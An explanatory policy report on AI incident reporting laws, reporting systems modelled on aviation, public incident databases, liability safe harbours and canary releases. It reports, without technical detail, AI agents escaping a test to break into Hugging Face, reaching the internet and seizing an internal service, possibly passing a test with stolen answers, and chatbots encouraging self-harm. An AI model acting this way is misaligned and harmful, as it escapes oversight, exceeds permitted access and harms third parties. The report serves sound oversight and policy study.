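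None of these laws expressly starts the clock on day 0. Consumer product rules treat a company as knowing what a diligent investigation would have found, but the AI laws contain no such wording. If the engineer had opened the alert 90 days later, every deadline in the table would have fallen 90 days later too, and the company would have missed none of them. A three-day reporting deadline instead of a 15-day one shortens only the delay after recognition, and in most known cases the delay before recognition was much longer. The AI Act partly fills this gap by requiring providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, so a provider that never looked could be in breach of the monitoring duty.

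### The federal steps of October 2026

The United States has no federal law that generally requires AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella describe the rules that apply to businesses generally. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it matters to investors. All 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. A company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked and no investor or consumer lost anything. A bill in Congress would require reports of attempts to evade human oversight.

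The White House tried to fill the gap with an announcement. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false homicide tip, the leaders of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, published the full statement and noted that it left enforcement and penalties unclear. The statement also does not define an incident or specify which event starts the clock for "immediately". Anthropic had found the cases in late September and told the State Department about the visa applications on October 8, which the task force evidently considered too slow.

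Neither a statement like this nor the accord that President Trump signed with AI companies in September is legally binding, although he called the accord "morally binding". At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, to build a system for companies to report breaches and similar problems. It discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The 120 days end in mid-February 2027.

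NIST, NSA and CISA published the voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) the next day. A control incident, in which an agent oversteps its operator's limits, must involve "significant uninstructed actions". This excludes cases in which an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, for example with hidden instructions on a web page. In a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or information is the target. One event can be both, but an agent may cause a control incident without any hacking, for example by making an unauthorised payment. Hoefer notes that the document creates channels for reporting to the three agencies both control incidents and near-misses, which need only present a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident.

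By November the task force had moved from warning companies to proposing protection for them. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, reports that the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months, because fear of punishment might be stopping companies from sharing information. Eastland describes the relief as aimed at AI companies that report critical incidents, but Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), which summarises a think tank's newsletter, describes it as relief for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks. Under either account, the relief would cover action by regulators and would not stop a victim from suing.

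On December 3, the task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

### The Hugging Face break-in under these laws

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into another company, Hugging Face. California found that the incident did not meet the threshold in SB 53, though it looks like the kind of event a reporting law should cover.

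Nobody was physically hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined its conditions that July. The agents may have deceived OpenAI by completing its test with stolen answers, but they may just have used every available means, and it was unclear whether they tried to hide this. The exception for tests arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially increased catastrophic risk, because a break-in with limited losses is far less severe than mass injury.

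Officials would need the details of an incident to judge any of this, and reports exist to provide those details. Arnold and Llerena conclude that deception or loss of control should be enough to require a report, but that companies should also report events that are unexpected or that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. New York's shorter deadline would not have helped, because its law defines the event the same way.

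In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but whether it had to is disputed. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the EU AI Act required the report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the incident was reportable but that similar future incidents may not be.

The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, except for real-world testing. MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. The code of practice, however, covers a model's whole life. The agents in July used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released. If a future break-in involves only an unreleased model, its developer will have a stronger argument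 that the Act does not apply, even though such models may be the most capable and have the fewest safeguards. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The deadlines themselves would have made little difference. OpenAI recognised on July 20 that its models were responsible and announced the incident publicly the next day. If every law had covered the event and been in force, reports would have been due on July 23 in New York, July 25 under the EU code and August 4 in California.

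A broader definition might have mattered much more. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission, which was probably a control incident as NIST, NSA and CISA now define it. A report then would have reached officials about six weeks before the break-in. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. A 72-hour clock starting that day would have run out on July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Officials might not have stopped the tests, but OpenAI's staff would have had to describe the events to someone outside the company, and they might have judged the danger differently.

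### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues studied how such definitions perform on more than one case. They drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, based partly on rules for epidemics, banking and nuclear accidents:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Is the incident within the rules' scope, or does an exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
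3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these requires escalation even if nobody has yet been hurt.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assessors judge them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
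7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The researchers then applied the criteria to ten incidents. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
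| State-sponsored hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Users make sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| Russian-funded influence campaigns | Escalate | Linked, cross-border and irreversible |
| Russian-linked websites plant propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Linked, cross-border and irreversible |
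| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposes its database | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its work | Alert | Warning sign without severe harm |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI does not report the Tumbler Ridge shooter | Discard | AI not treated as a cause |

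The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part. The ricin case is circular in the same way that Arnold and Llerena found SB 53 to be, because investigators would have to establish whether a chatbot helped before the case could meet the criteria for attention.

The results for deepfakes and psychological harm depend heavily on judgment. Neither reached level 4, the severity needed for escalation, in any single category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine categories. Gomez and colleagues escalated them by assessing many cases as one cluster, but other assessors could reasonably have left them at level 3. The team also tested its own criteria on a small set of incidents, so the exercise is better evidence of where definitions fail than of how often they fail.

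Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns in the EU and California rules, and in some cases in their own criteria, that cause under-detection:

1. Most triggers require confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but never learn what that person did next. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report any case of smallpox at once.
2. The rules assess incidents one at a time. At its peak Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour, or some 160,000 a day, and each one alone might rate only 2 or 3 for severity. EU rules for banks make them add up computer failures that share a root cause. The EU code lets AI companies group similar incidents in one report, but grouping saves paperwork and does not make minor incidents reportable.
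3. Some thresholds are impossible to test in practice. A developer cannot easily tell from its logs whether someone has suffered "serious harm" to their health or whether a system has infringed a fundamental right. SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion are clear but miss, for example, a breach that causes psychological harm among 10,000 users. The banking rules use several smaller numbers, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.
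4. The rules look for events, so they miss harms that have no beginning or end.

The researchers also considered detection latency as a criterion, but rejected it because it is a property of the monitoring rather than the incident. Excluding it is sensible for deciding how serious an incident is, but it means that an event nobody noticed for a year gets the same result as an otherwise identical one that a company caught in an hour, although the first reveals a much bigger weakness in monitoring.

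### Standing harms and tolerance limits

The fourth pattern is standing harms, which Gomez and colleagues call "standing conditions". Their main example is the roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week who OpenAI estimates show mental health risk factors. They also cite an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to disempower the user, for instance by distorting their beliefs or replacing their judgment, but the share grew between late 2024 and late 2025.

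When an AI system causes harm steadily, without a distinct event, a law triggered by such events never requires a report. Requiring a report whenever such harm exists would mean one every day, and officials would soon stop reading them. The proposed remedy is to set a tolerated range for the rate of harm and act when the rate leaves it. Banks already treat fraud this way, expecting some losses every month and escalating only when losses exceed a set limit.

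For AI, the researchers propose that companies and regulators first agree on categories of harm, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's only partly overlap. Companies would then measure the rate of harm in each category continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Finally, someone would set limits on those rates, based on a sudden spike, a sustained rise or a fixed ceiling, for example.

Suppose a chatbot has 700 million weekly users, of whom 0.07%, or 490,000, show signs of serious distress, and the limit is 0.08%, or 560,000. If users are independent, chance would typically move the weekly count by only about 700, so it would almost never cause a false alarm. A change in measurement could easily cause one. If a new version of the company's classifier wrongly flagged one more user in 10,000, the count would rise by 70,000 and reach the limit without any change in anyone's health. To tell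 whether the rise was real, the company would need to run both versions side by side for a while.

Limits based on change have a deeper weakness, because they treat the starting level as acceptable. The 490,000 people in this example would never trigger a report, however much the chatbot contributed to their distress. A slow rise can also go unreported. If the company resets its baseline every year and tolerates increases of up to 10%, a rate that grows by 5% a year will be 63% higher after ten years without crossing the limit. A fixed ceiling would prevent this, but somebody would have to decide how much harm is tolerable, and so far only the companies have the data.

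### The case for narrow thresholds

Gomez and colleagues favour mandatory reporting because developers usually see the danger first and have the least reason to report it. But a broad duty to report has drawbacks, so lawmakers had some reason to keep theirs narrow.

The most obvious drawback of a broad reporting law is the demand it puts on officials' attention. Suppose an agency can examine 50 reports a week. Under a narrow law it receives ten, five of which reveal a serious fault, and it finds all five. Under a broad law it receives 1,000, of which 25 reveal a serious fault. If officials chose 50 at random, they would find only one or two of the 25. To find five, they would have to sort the reports at least four times better than chance. Large volumes can occur in practice. When Anthropic searched its old test records for signs of internet access, 9.2 million transcripts matched, and it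 found no other intrusion as serious as those it already knew about.

Reporting also takes time from the people trying to stop the harm. Arnold and Llerena, who want broader laws, accept this. They think only a few of the most severe incidents need a rapid response from the authorities, and that many others, including the Hugging Face break-in, could have more relaxed deadlines. If reporting quickly would interfere with the repair, a company could send a bare notice and explain later. Overlapping rules add to the work, since one break-in might require separate reports under an AI law, a securities rule and the data breach laws of several states. The White House task force has asked for less duplication.

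Broad reporting duties, like the fear of lawsuits, can discourage companies from searching their logs. Requiring reports only for actual injuries weakens this effect, because companies won't have to report most of what they find.

These costs come mostly from long or urgent reports. The existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, so they could cover many more events without adding much cost. The narrow definitions also do little to give officials new information, which is their main purpose, because an accident that injures more than 50 people will be in the news within hours. Officials' limited attention is a harder problem. If they receive thousands of short reports, they need some way to rank them, and NIST, NSA and CISA still list severity scores for control incidents as future work.

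## Reporting systems that collect weak signals early

AI incident laws mostly require companies to report incidents they have already recognised. A reporting system can help earlier, when several people have each seen something odd and none of them knows it matters.

A reporting system can reveal harm earlier by raising the fraction of harms that get reported. If a simpler form and a promise of confidentiality raised that fraction from 1% to 5%, the number of harms needed for a 95% chance of at least one report would fall from about 300 to 60.

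Pooling reports helps even if the fraction of harms reported stays the same. Suppose ten hospitals use the same diagnostic model, and each would investigate after five similar complaints. If each has received one, none of them investigates, but someone who could see all ten would have twice the number needed.

Near misses provide signals before anyone is hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a study of nine American industries, cites an estimate from medicine of up to 300 near misses for every harm. At that ratio, if people reported only 1% of near misses, there would be three reports for every harm, and a 75% chance that a report came before the first harm.

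A 1974 plane crash shows what can happen when airlines don't pool safety reports. On December 1, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

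### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The crash led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, to create the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA pays for it, but NASA, the space agency, has run it since April 1976 because NASA has no power to punish pilots or airlines. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report anything they think unsafe. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

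1. Two analysts with aviation experience read each report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation able to fix it.
2. They combine reports about the same event, and may telephone a reporter to clarify something.
3. They return the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, which serves as proof of filing, and remove all other identifying data.
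4. They add selected reports to a public database and destroy the originals.

Reporters also get limited protection from penalties. If a pilot breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA may still find a violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This protection does not apply if the violation was deliberate, involved a crime or an accident, or showed that the pilot was unqualified. Nor does it apply if the FAA has found another violation by the same pilot in the previous five years. The ten days run from the violation, or from when the pilot knew or should have known of it, so the rule includes a form of constructive notice.

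By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, puts the cost of processing reports at about $3 million a year, or about $24 for each of the 126,000 expected that year. About 85% of the reports reach NASA through airlines' internal reporting systems. Most people who report to NASA have also told their employer, so NASA's independence cannot be the only reason they are candid.

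There is good evidence that the reports uncover hazards. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could miss in bad weather, even though the marking met the official standard. Another alert revealed that two charts gave different directions for aircraft circling near a navigation beacon while they wait, and the FAA set a date to correct them. A third, about procedures at Charlotte airport, turned out to concern one controller's mistaken instructions. NASA also says the reports considerably influenced the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities at critical stages of a flight.

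NASA says the number of crashes the system has prevented is unknowable. The whole country has used it since 1976, so there is no comparable group of airlines without it.

### Why the aviation model may not work for AI

NASA runs a very similar system for railways, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined by 2022. Some later left because they thought it ineffective. NASA expected about 4,000 railway reports in 2025, at roughly the same total cost as the aviation system. The railway system also gave workers a neutral agency to report to and protection from penalties, so these two features are evidently not enough to make a system succeed.

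AI companies may be even harder to recruit than railways. They compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details that investigators might need. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. AI harms also occur in many industries, so no single group of experts could interpret them all.

Another difference is who needs protection. A pilot who nearly causes a crash usually knows it and could lose their licence. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot has usually done nothing wrong, and the penalties would fall on the company. A promise to waive penalties also gives the company little reason to report when few laws would impose any. AI companies probably have more to fear from lawsuits, which a regulator cannot waive.

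### Choices in designing a reporting system

People tend to complain to whoever sold them the product. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A government form for AI harms would therefore miss most complaints unless companies passed them on.

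A larger share of incidents gets reported when there are several ways to report them. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA, through one main system and at least ten others. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. But too many channels cause confusion. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids this by acting as a single contact point for reports of oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies, and passing each report to the right agency.

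Mandatory reporting is useful when a company would rather say nothing. By one estimate, manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit 90% of the reports in the main US database on drugs and medical devices. Wei and Heim also cite Kesari, who found that identity theft complaints fell by about 10% when states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts that included the encryption key. When states closed this loophole, complaints fell by about 13%.

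A duty to report near misses is harder to enforce, because people outside the company may not know that one occurred. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a hybrid in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, in which AI developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events and anyone could report other problems voluntarily. The table shows how some existing systems combine these choices, according to the paper.

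| System | Who must report | Legal protection for reporters | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS (aviation) | Nobody | Yes | Anonymised reports |
| MedWatch (drugs and medical devices) | Manufacturers | For voluntary reports | Yes |
| California data breach reports | Organisations whose breaches affect Californians | No | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center (software flaws) | Nobody | No | Yes |
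| AI Incident Database | Nobody | No formal protection | Yes |

The fields on an incident form affect what analysts can learn. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft form for serious incidents has separate fields for the dates when an incident started, ended and was detected. An authority could use the start and detection dates to estimate how long detection took. The end date is ambiguous because it could mean when the company fixed the system or when the harm stopped. The OECD's form also covers how people were using the system and whether the system was the direct cause. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes attaching technical documents.

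Long forms suit companies that have already investigated an incident, but they would discourage a user who has only noticed something strange. An early report may need to say only which system was involved, when the event happened and what went wrong. Users rarely know which version of a model they are using, so the provider would have to add the version. Analysts could then check whether one version accounts for an unusual share of the reports.

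Whoever analyses the reports needs both expertise and trust. A regulator can order a company to fix a fault, but people may report less to it, and it may not welcome reports that make its own work look bad. NASA, by contrast, can alert an airport to a hazard but cannot make the airport respond. People analysing AI incidents would also lack agreed methods for investigating them.

One remedy is to require the company responsible to answer each alert by a fixed date, even if only to explain why it will not act. This would also create a record of when the company learned of the danger, which could later prove that it had actual notice.

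### Databases that depend on the press

The best-known public collections of AI failures are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, and editors review each submission. By October 2025 the database contained about 1,200 incidents, supported by 5,300 reports. The OECD's software searches news websites and classifies what it finds.

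Both databases rely mainly on news coverage, so they usually record a harm only after a journalist has reported it. In the AI Incident Database's records on self-driving vehicles, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between an incident and its report. A few very late reports raise this average, and the study's fitted curve implies a median of about 17 days. The databases are therefore more useful for connecting known cases than for discovering new ones.

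*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that news coverage also favours sudden, dramatic events reported in English. An ongoing harm that costs each of a million people a little money may never appear in either database.

### Channels to the companies themselves

If users can report harm directly to a developer, it doesn't have to wait for a journalist to uncover the problem. Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems. Wei and Heim found that some developers elsewhere have no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms do not always capture what happened. A company that receives only a thumbs-down, for example, cannot tell whether the answer was dull or put someone in hospital. Deployers need channels too, because a patient harmed by a hospital's diagnostic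 software will complain to the hospital.

Outside researchers can find flaws that ordinary users would never notice. In cybersecurity, a researcher usually reports a flaw privately and gives the company time to fix it before publishing. The CERT Coordination Center, which a US defence agency and Carnegie Mellon University set up after a computer worm spread across the internet in 1988, helps coordinate such reports. This process works less well for AI, because a company often cannot fix a model's bad behaviour with a single patch and may only be able to make it rarer.

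Researchers may also worry that a company will sue them or close their accounts for testing its model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned, recommends safe harbours for outside evaluators. These rules protect people from legal consequences if they meet certain conditions.

Companies can also warn each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, attempts at unauthorised access and dangerous new capabilities. The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says the details of how it is used are unclear. The forum's own *Information Sharing,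 Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) stresses the need to get usable information to the right people in time. Yet it was OpenAI's public announcement that prompted Anthropic to search its test records in July 2026.

### Counting use as well as reports

Even a system that receives many reports can mislead people who look only at the total, because three quantities determine it:

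reports = uses × harm rate × reporting fraction

Suppose reports of harm from a chatbot rise from 100 to 180 a month while its use doubles. If people report the same share of harms as before, harms per use have fallen by 10%. But if they report only half that share, harms per use have risen by 80%.

Abraham and colleagues borrow methods from public health, where officials have long had to work with late and incomplete reports of disease. They estimate how many recent incidents have yet to be reported, divide by a measure of use (or "exposure"), and correct for bursts of media attention. They then assign each type of incident to one of six phases:

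1. No evidence that it has occurred
2. Rare
3. Expanding rapidly, without effective safeguards
4. Common and steady ("endemic"), without effective safeguards
5. Endemic, with safeguards that reduce the harm
6. Rare because safeguards work

The phases are meant to guide the response. A rare harm may need only monitoring, while a rapidly expanding one needs immediate investigation.

They tested the method on self-driving vehicles, because California records both collisions and miles driven. They classified each month twice, once from press reports and once from the state's collision records. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with about 9.7% expected by chance. The state data contained five marked shifts in the number of collisions, and the press data reproduced only two.

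The researchers conclude that a panel of experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one input. They illustrate this by reading the press reports for signs of when companies entered or left the California market. That is a sensible use of the database, but the researchers already knew the industry's history, and no independent panel has tried this.

For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), there are no official records to check against. Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the number of people who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. With this correction, the risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the number of incidents surged. But the analysis used data up to September 2025, so someone looking in March 2022 might not have seen the change.

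A study of chatbots and self-harm by Mengesha and colleagues shows how much the exposure figure matters. They estimate that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024, and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad conversations rose by two thirds, even though their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

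After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, the OECD monitor contained one relevant case from 2024 and three from 2025. Many of the bad conversations may have caused no injury, but the comparison shows how little of this problem reaches the news. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and OpenAI measured its rates of bad answers on especially difficult conversations, so the true numbers may be lower. Allowing for such errors, the researchers estimated only a 59% probability that chatbots had become safer per conversation while use grew.

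Providers could replace most of this guesswork by publishing how many people use each system and for what.

### GovAI's proposals

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara of the research organisation GovAI, reports that the public learned of that year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had broken into, and AI developers' own disclosures. Kara concludes that existing reporting laws have important gaps. The table applies his seven proposals to the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

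| Proposal | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI might have had to report in late May, when staff saw an agent reach the internet without permission |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Nobody would have had to ask whether an exemption for testing applied |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | Outsiders would have examined why staff let the test continue after the June 27 alert |
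| Make it easier to tell whose agent is acting | Hugging Face might have known whom to call as soon as it detected the intrusion |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigators could have relied on complete records from May to July |
| Try out safe harbours | OpenAI would have had less to lose by reporting the earlier events |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Anthropic might have searched its own records before July 23 |

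Reporting near misses and identifying AI agents would shorten the time it takes to detect harm the most. Keeping data would help uncover failures that nobody suspects yet, since a company cannot search logs it has deleted. Investigations and repair plans begin after a failure is recognized, so they mainly prevent it from happening again.

Kara's proposal on near misses goes further than the hybrid that Gailmard and colleagues favour. They want mandatory reporting to start with a few severe kinds of event, because a broad or vague duty could leave officials with too many poor reports. The two positions may not be far apart, since a law could name a few specific near misses, such as an agent gaining internet access that its operator had not allowed. Such a law would have covered the May sighting without requiring a report of every wrong answer.

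### Candour against the victim's right to know

The hardest choice is how far to protect companies that report. Supporters of confidentiality argue that people will not write down their mistakes if a lawyer can later use the report against them. In a survey of healthcare workers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, recommends liability safe harbours for this reason.

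Their best argument is that victims do not benefit from a report that nobody writes. In the earlier example of the medicine service, the company fixed its fault on day 40, after 400 wrong doses. Suppose an engineer had noticed a wrong dose on day 5 and, because the law protected such reports, the company had reported and fixed the fault that evening. Some of the families affected might have had a weaker case in court, but there would have been 50 wrong doses instead of 400.

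Opponents reply that the same secrecy can allow a danger to continue. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to hide product defects from the public. People who do not know about a defect cannot avoid it, and those it has injured may not realise they have a claim. Those who sue for negligence often also need to prove what the company knew and when.

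Lawsuits can also shorten the time it takes to detect harm. An expert working for a bereaved family, not General Motors' own investigators, discovered that the company had changed its ignition switch. If a safe harbour had kept the relevant documents out of court, the fault might have lasted longer.

The evidence that confidentiality encourages reporting is weaker than it first appears. The 72% figure records what physicians said they would do, not what they did. The railway system offered protection but attracted few companies. California publishes its data breach reports and does not protect the organisations that file them.

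Aviation reporting is also a limited precedent. Its penalty waiver excludes accidents, and most reported events have no victims. The waiver protects individuals rather than companies, and only from the FAA's penalties. The system is therefore a good model for reporting near misses, but not for reporting injuries an AI system has already caused.

Even a near miss may later matter to a victim. If the medicine company confidentially reported a wrong dose on day 5, left the fault in place and injured a child on day 38, the earlier report would be the family's best evidence. Lawmakers could end the protection if the company did not fix the fault promptly. They could also protect only the report itself, so that a court could still see the logs and emails behind it. They could also borrow aviation's time limit, which runs from when the reporter should have known of the problem, so that a company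 that failed to look for problems would lose its protection.

Protecting employees and outside researchers is easier to justify, because it encourages them to speak without shielding the company from claims by people it has harmed. IAPS suggests another incentive that needs no secrecy. Developers would pay a deposit and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith. Nobody yet knows how much legal protection would change what AI companies report, so it makes sense to try safe harbours on a small scale first, as GovAI proposes.

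## Releasing a change to a few users first

Better reporting brings signals in sooner, but a faulty update may already have reached every user by then. In a *canary release*, a company gives a change to a small share of users and watches for trouble before releasing it to everyone. The name comes from the canaries that miners once carried to warn them of poisonous gas, which affected the birds first.

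### How a canary release works

Most of Google's incidents begin with new software or changed settings, according to Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its handbook on running reliable services. The company makes these changes itself, so it can decide who gets them and when. A canary release usually goes as follows:

1. Engineers choose a share of traffic, say 1%, to receive the new version.
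2. They keep a comparison group on the old version over the same period. Comparing users before and after the change is risky, because people may use a service differently on a Monday than at the weekend.
3. They decide in advance what to measure and how much worse the canary group may do. Google suggests a dozen measures at most, chosen for how well they reflect problems that users would notice.
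4. They wait until the canary group has sent enough requests, of enough different kinds, to represent normal use.
5. If the results stay within the limits, they widen the release, often in stages. If not, they stop it and restore the old version.

The company has to measure the users who get the change separately from those who don't. In Google's example, a new version receives 5% of traffic and fails on 20% of those requests. The failure rate for the whole service is then only 1%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary errors.

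Setting the limits is harder. Limits that are too loose let bad changes pass, while limits that are too strict fail good changes so often that engineers start to ignore the canary or switch it off. False alarms add up across measures as they do across repeated checks. With 12 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change would fail at least one 46% of the time. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to a release tool that Netflix and Google built, suggests starting with an overall pass mark of 95 and experimenting from there.

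With chatbots, it is also safer to keep each user on one version for the whole test. If the new version answers someone's first question and the old version answers the second, the old version is continuing a conversation that the new one has already influenced.

The method seems to work well for ordinary software. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that the navigation app company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that affect users. That is the company's own estimate, and a navigation app's failures are probably easier to measure than a chatbot's bad advice.

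### A/B tests and shadow running

An *A/B test* also gives two versions to two groups of users, but it is used to find out which version they prefer, while a canary release is used to check whether the new version does damage. If people spend an extra hour a day with a new chatbot, that may therefore count as a success in an A/B test but as a warning sign in a canary release.

In *shadow running*, the company sends a copy of real traffic to the new version but shows users only the old version's answers. Google calls this "traffic teeing". It keeps users from following the new version's bad advice, but they also can't complain about it, so the company has to recognise the harm from the answers alone. The method is also awkward for AI agents, because a shadow copy could send real payments or delete real files.

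OpenAI has started to use a method similar to shadow running, described in its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It takes past conversations, removes the old model's reply and has a new model write another. Researchers then estimate how often the new model will misbehave after release. In tests on about 1.3 million conversations, the median estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. For one model, when the rate of a bad behaviour later changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

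The simulation cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It examines only one reply at a time, so it would miss a harm that builds up over a long exchange. It also cannot show how people will use a new model differently from the old one.

### What a canary can catch

Suppose a company's service gets a million uses a day, a new fault causes one harm per 100,000 uses, and monitoring catches half of the harms. By the rule of three, about six harms must occur before the company can be 95% confident that it has caught at least one. The company then needs three days to respond.

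| | Full release | 20% canary | 1% canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms per day | 10 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Time to 95% confidence of detection | 0.6 days | 3 days | 60 days |
| Harms by then | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Further harms during a three-day response | 30 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Chance of detection within three days | Almost 100% | 95% | 14% |

Detection takes 600,000 uses of the new version in every column, so six harms occur before the fault is detected, whether those uses take 0.6 days or 60. The canary reduces only the harm that occurs while the company responds. If the company could respond instantly, a canary would not change the number of people this fault harmed.

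Few companies would wait 60 days. A 1% canary that runs for three days has an 86% chance of missing the fault, after which the company would release the change to everyone. Releasing to everyone immediately would cause about 32 harms on average, two before the first detection and 30 during the response. Running the three-day canary first reduces the average to about 28.

Canaries do much better against common faults. If a fault harmed one use in 1,000, the 1% canary would reach 95% confidence in 0.6 days, and 30 more harms would occur during the response, compared with 3,000 after a full release.

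These figures assume that a single detected harm is enough to reveal the fault. If complaints are the only signal, and similar ones arrive even without the fault, a small canary is almost useless. In the earlier example, a service got 100 ordinary complaints a day, and a fault that added five a day took 36 days to detect. A 1% canary would receive one ordinary complaint a day and one more every 20 days because of the fault, so the same test would need 3,600 days, or almost ten years, to detect it.

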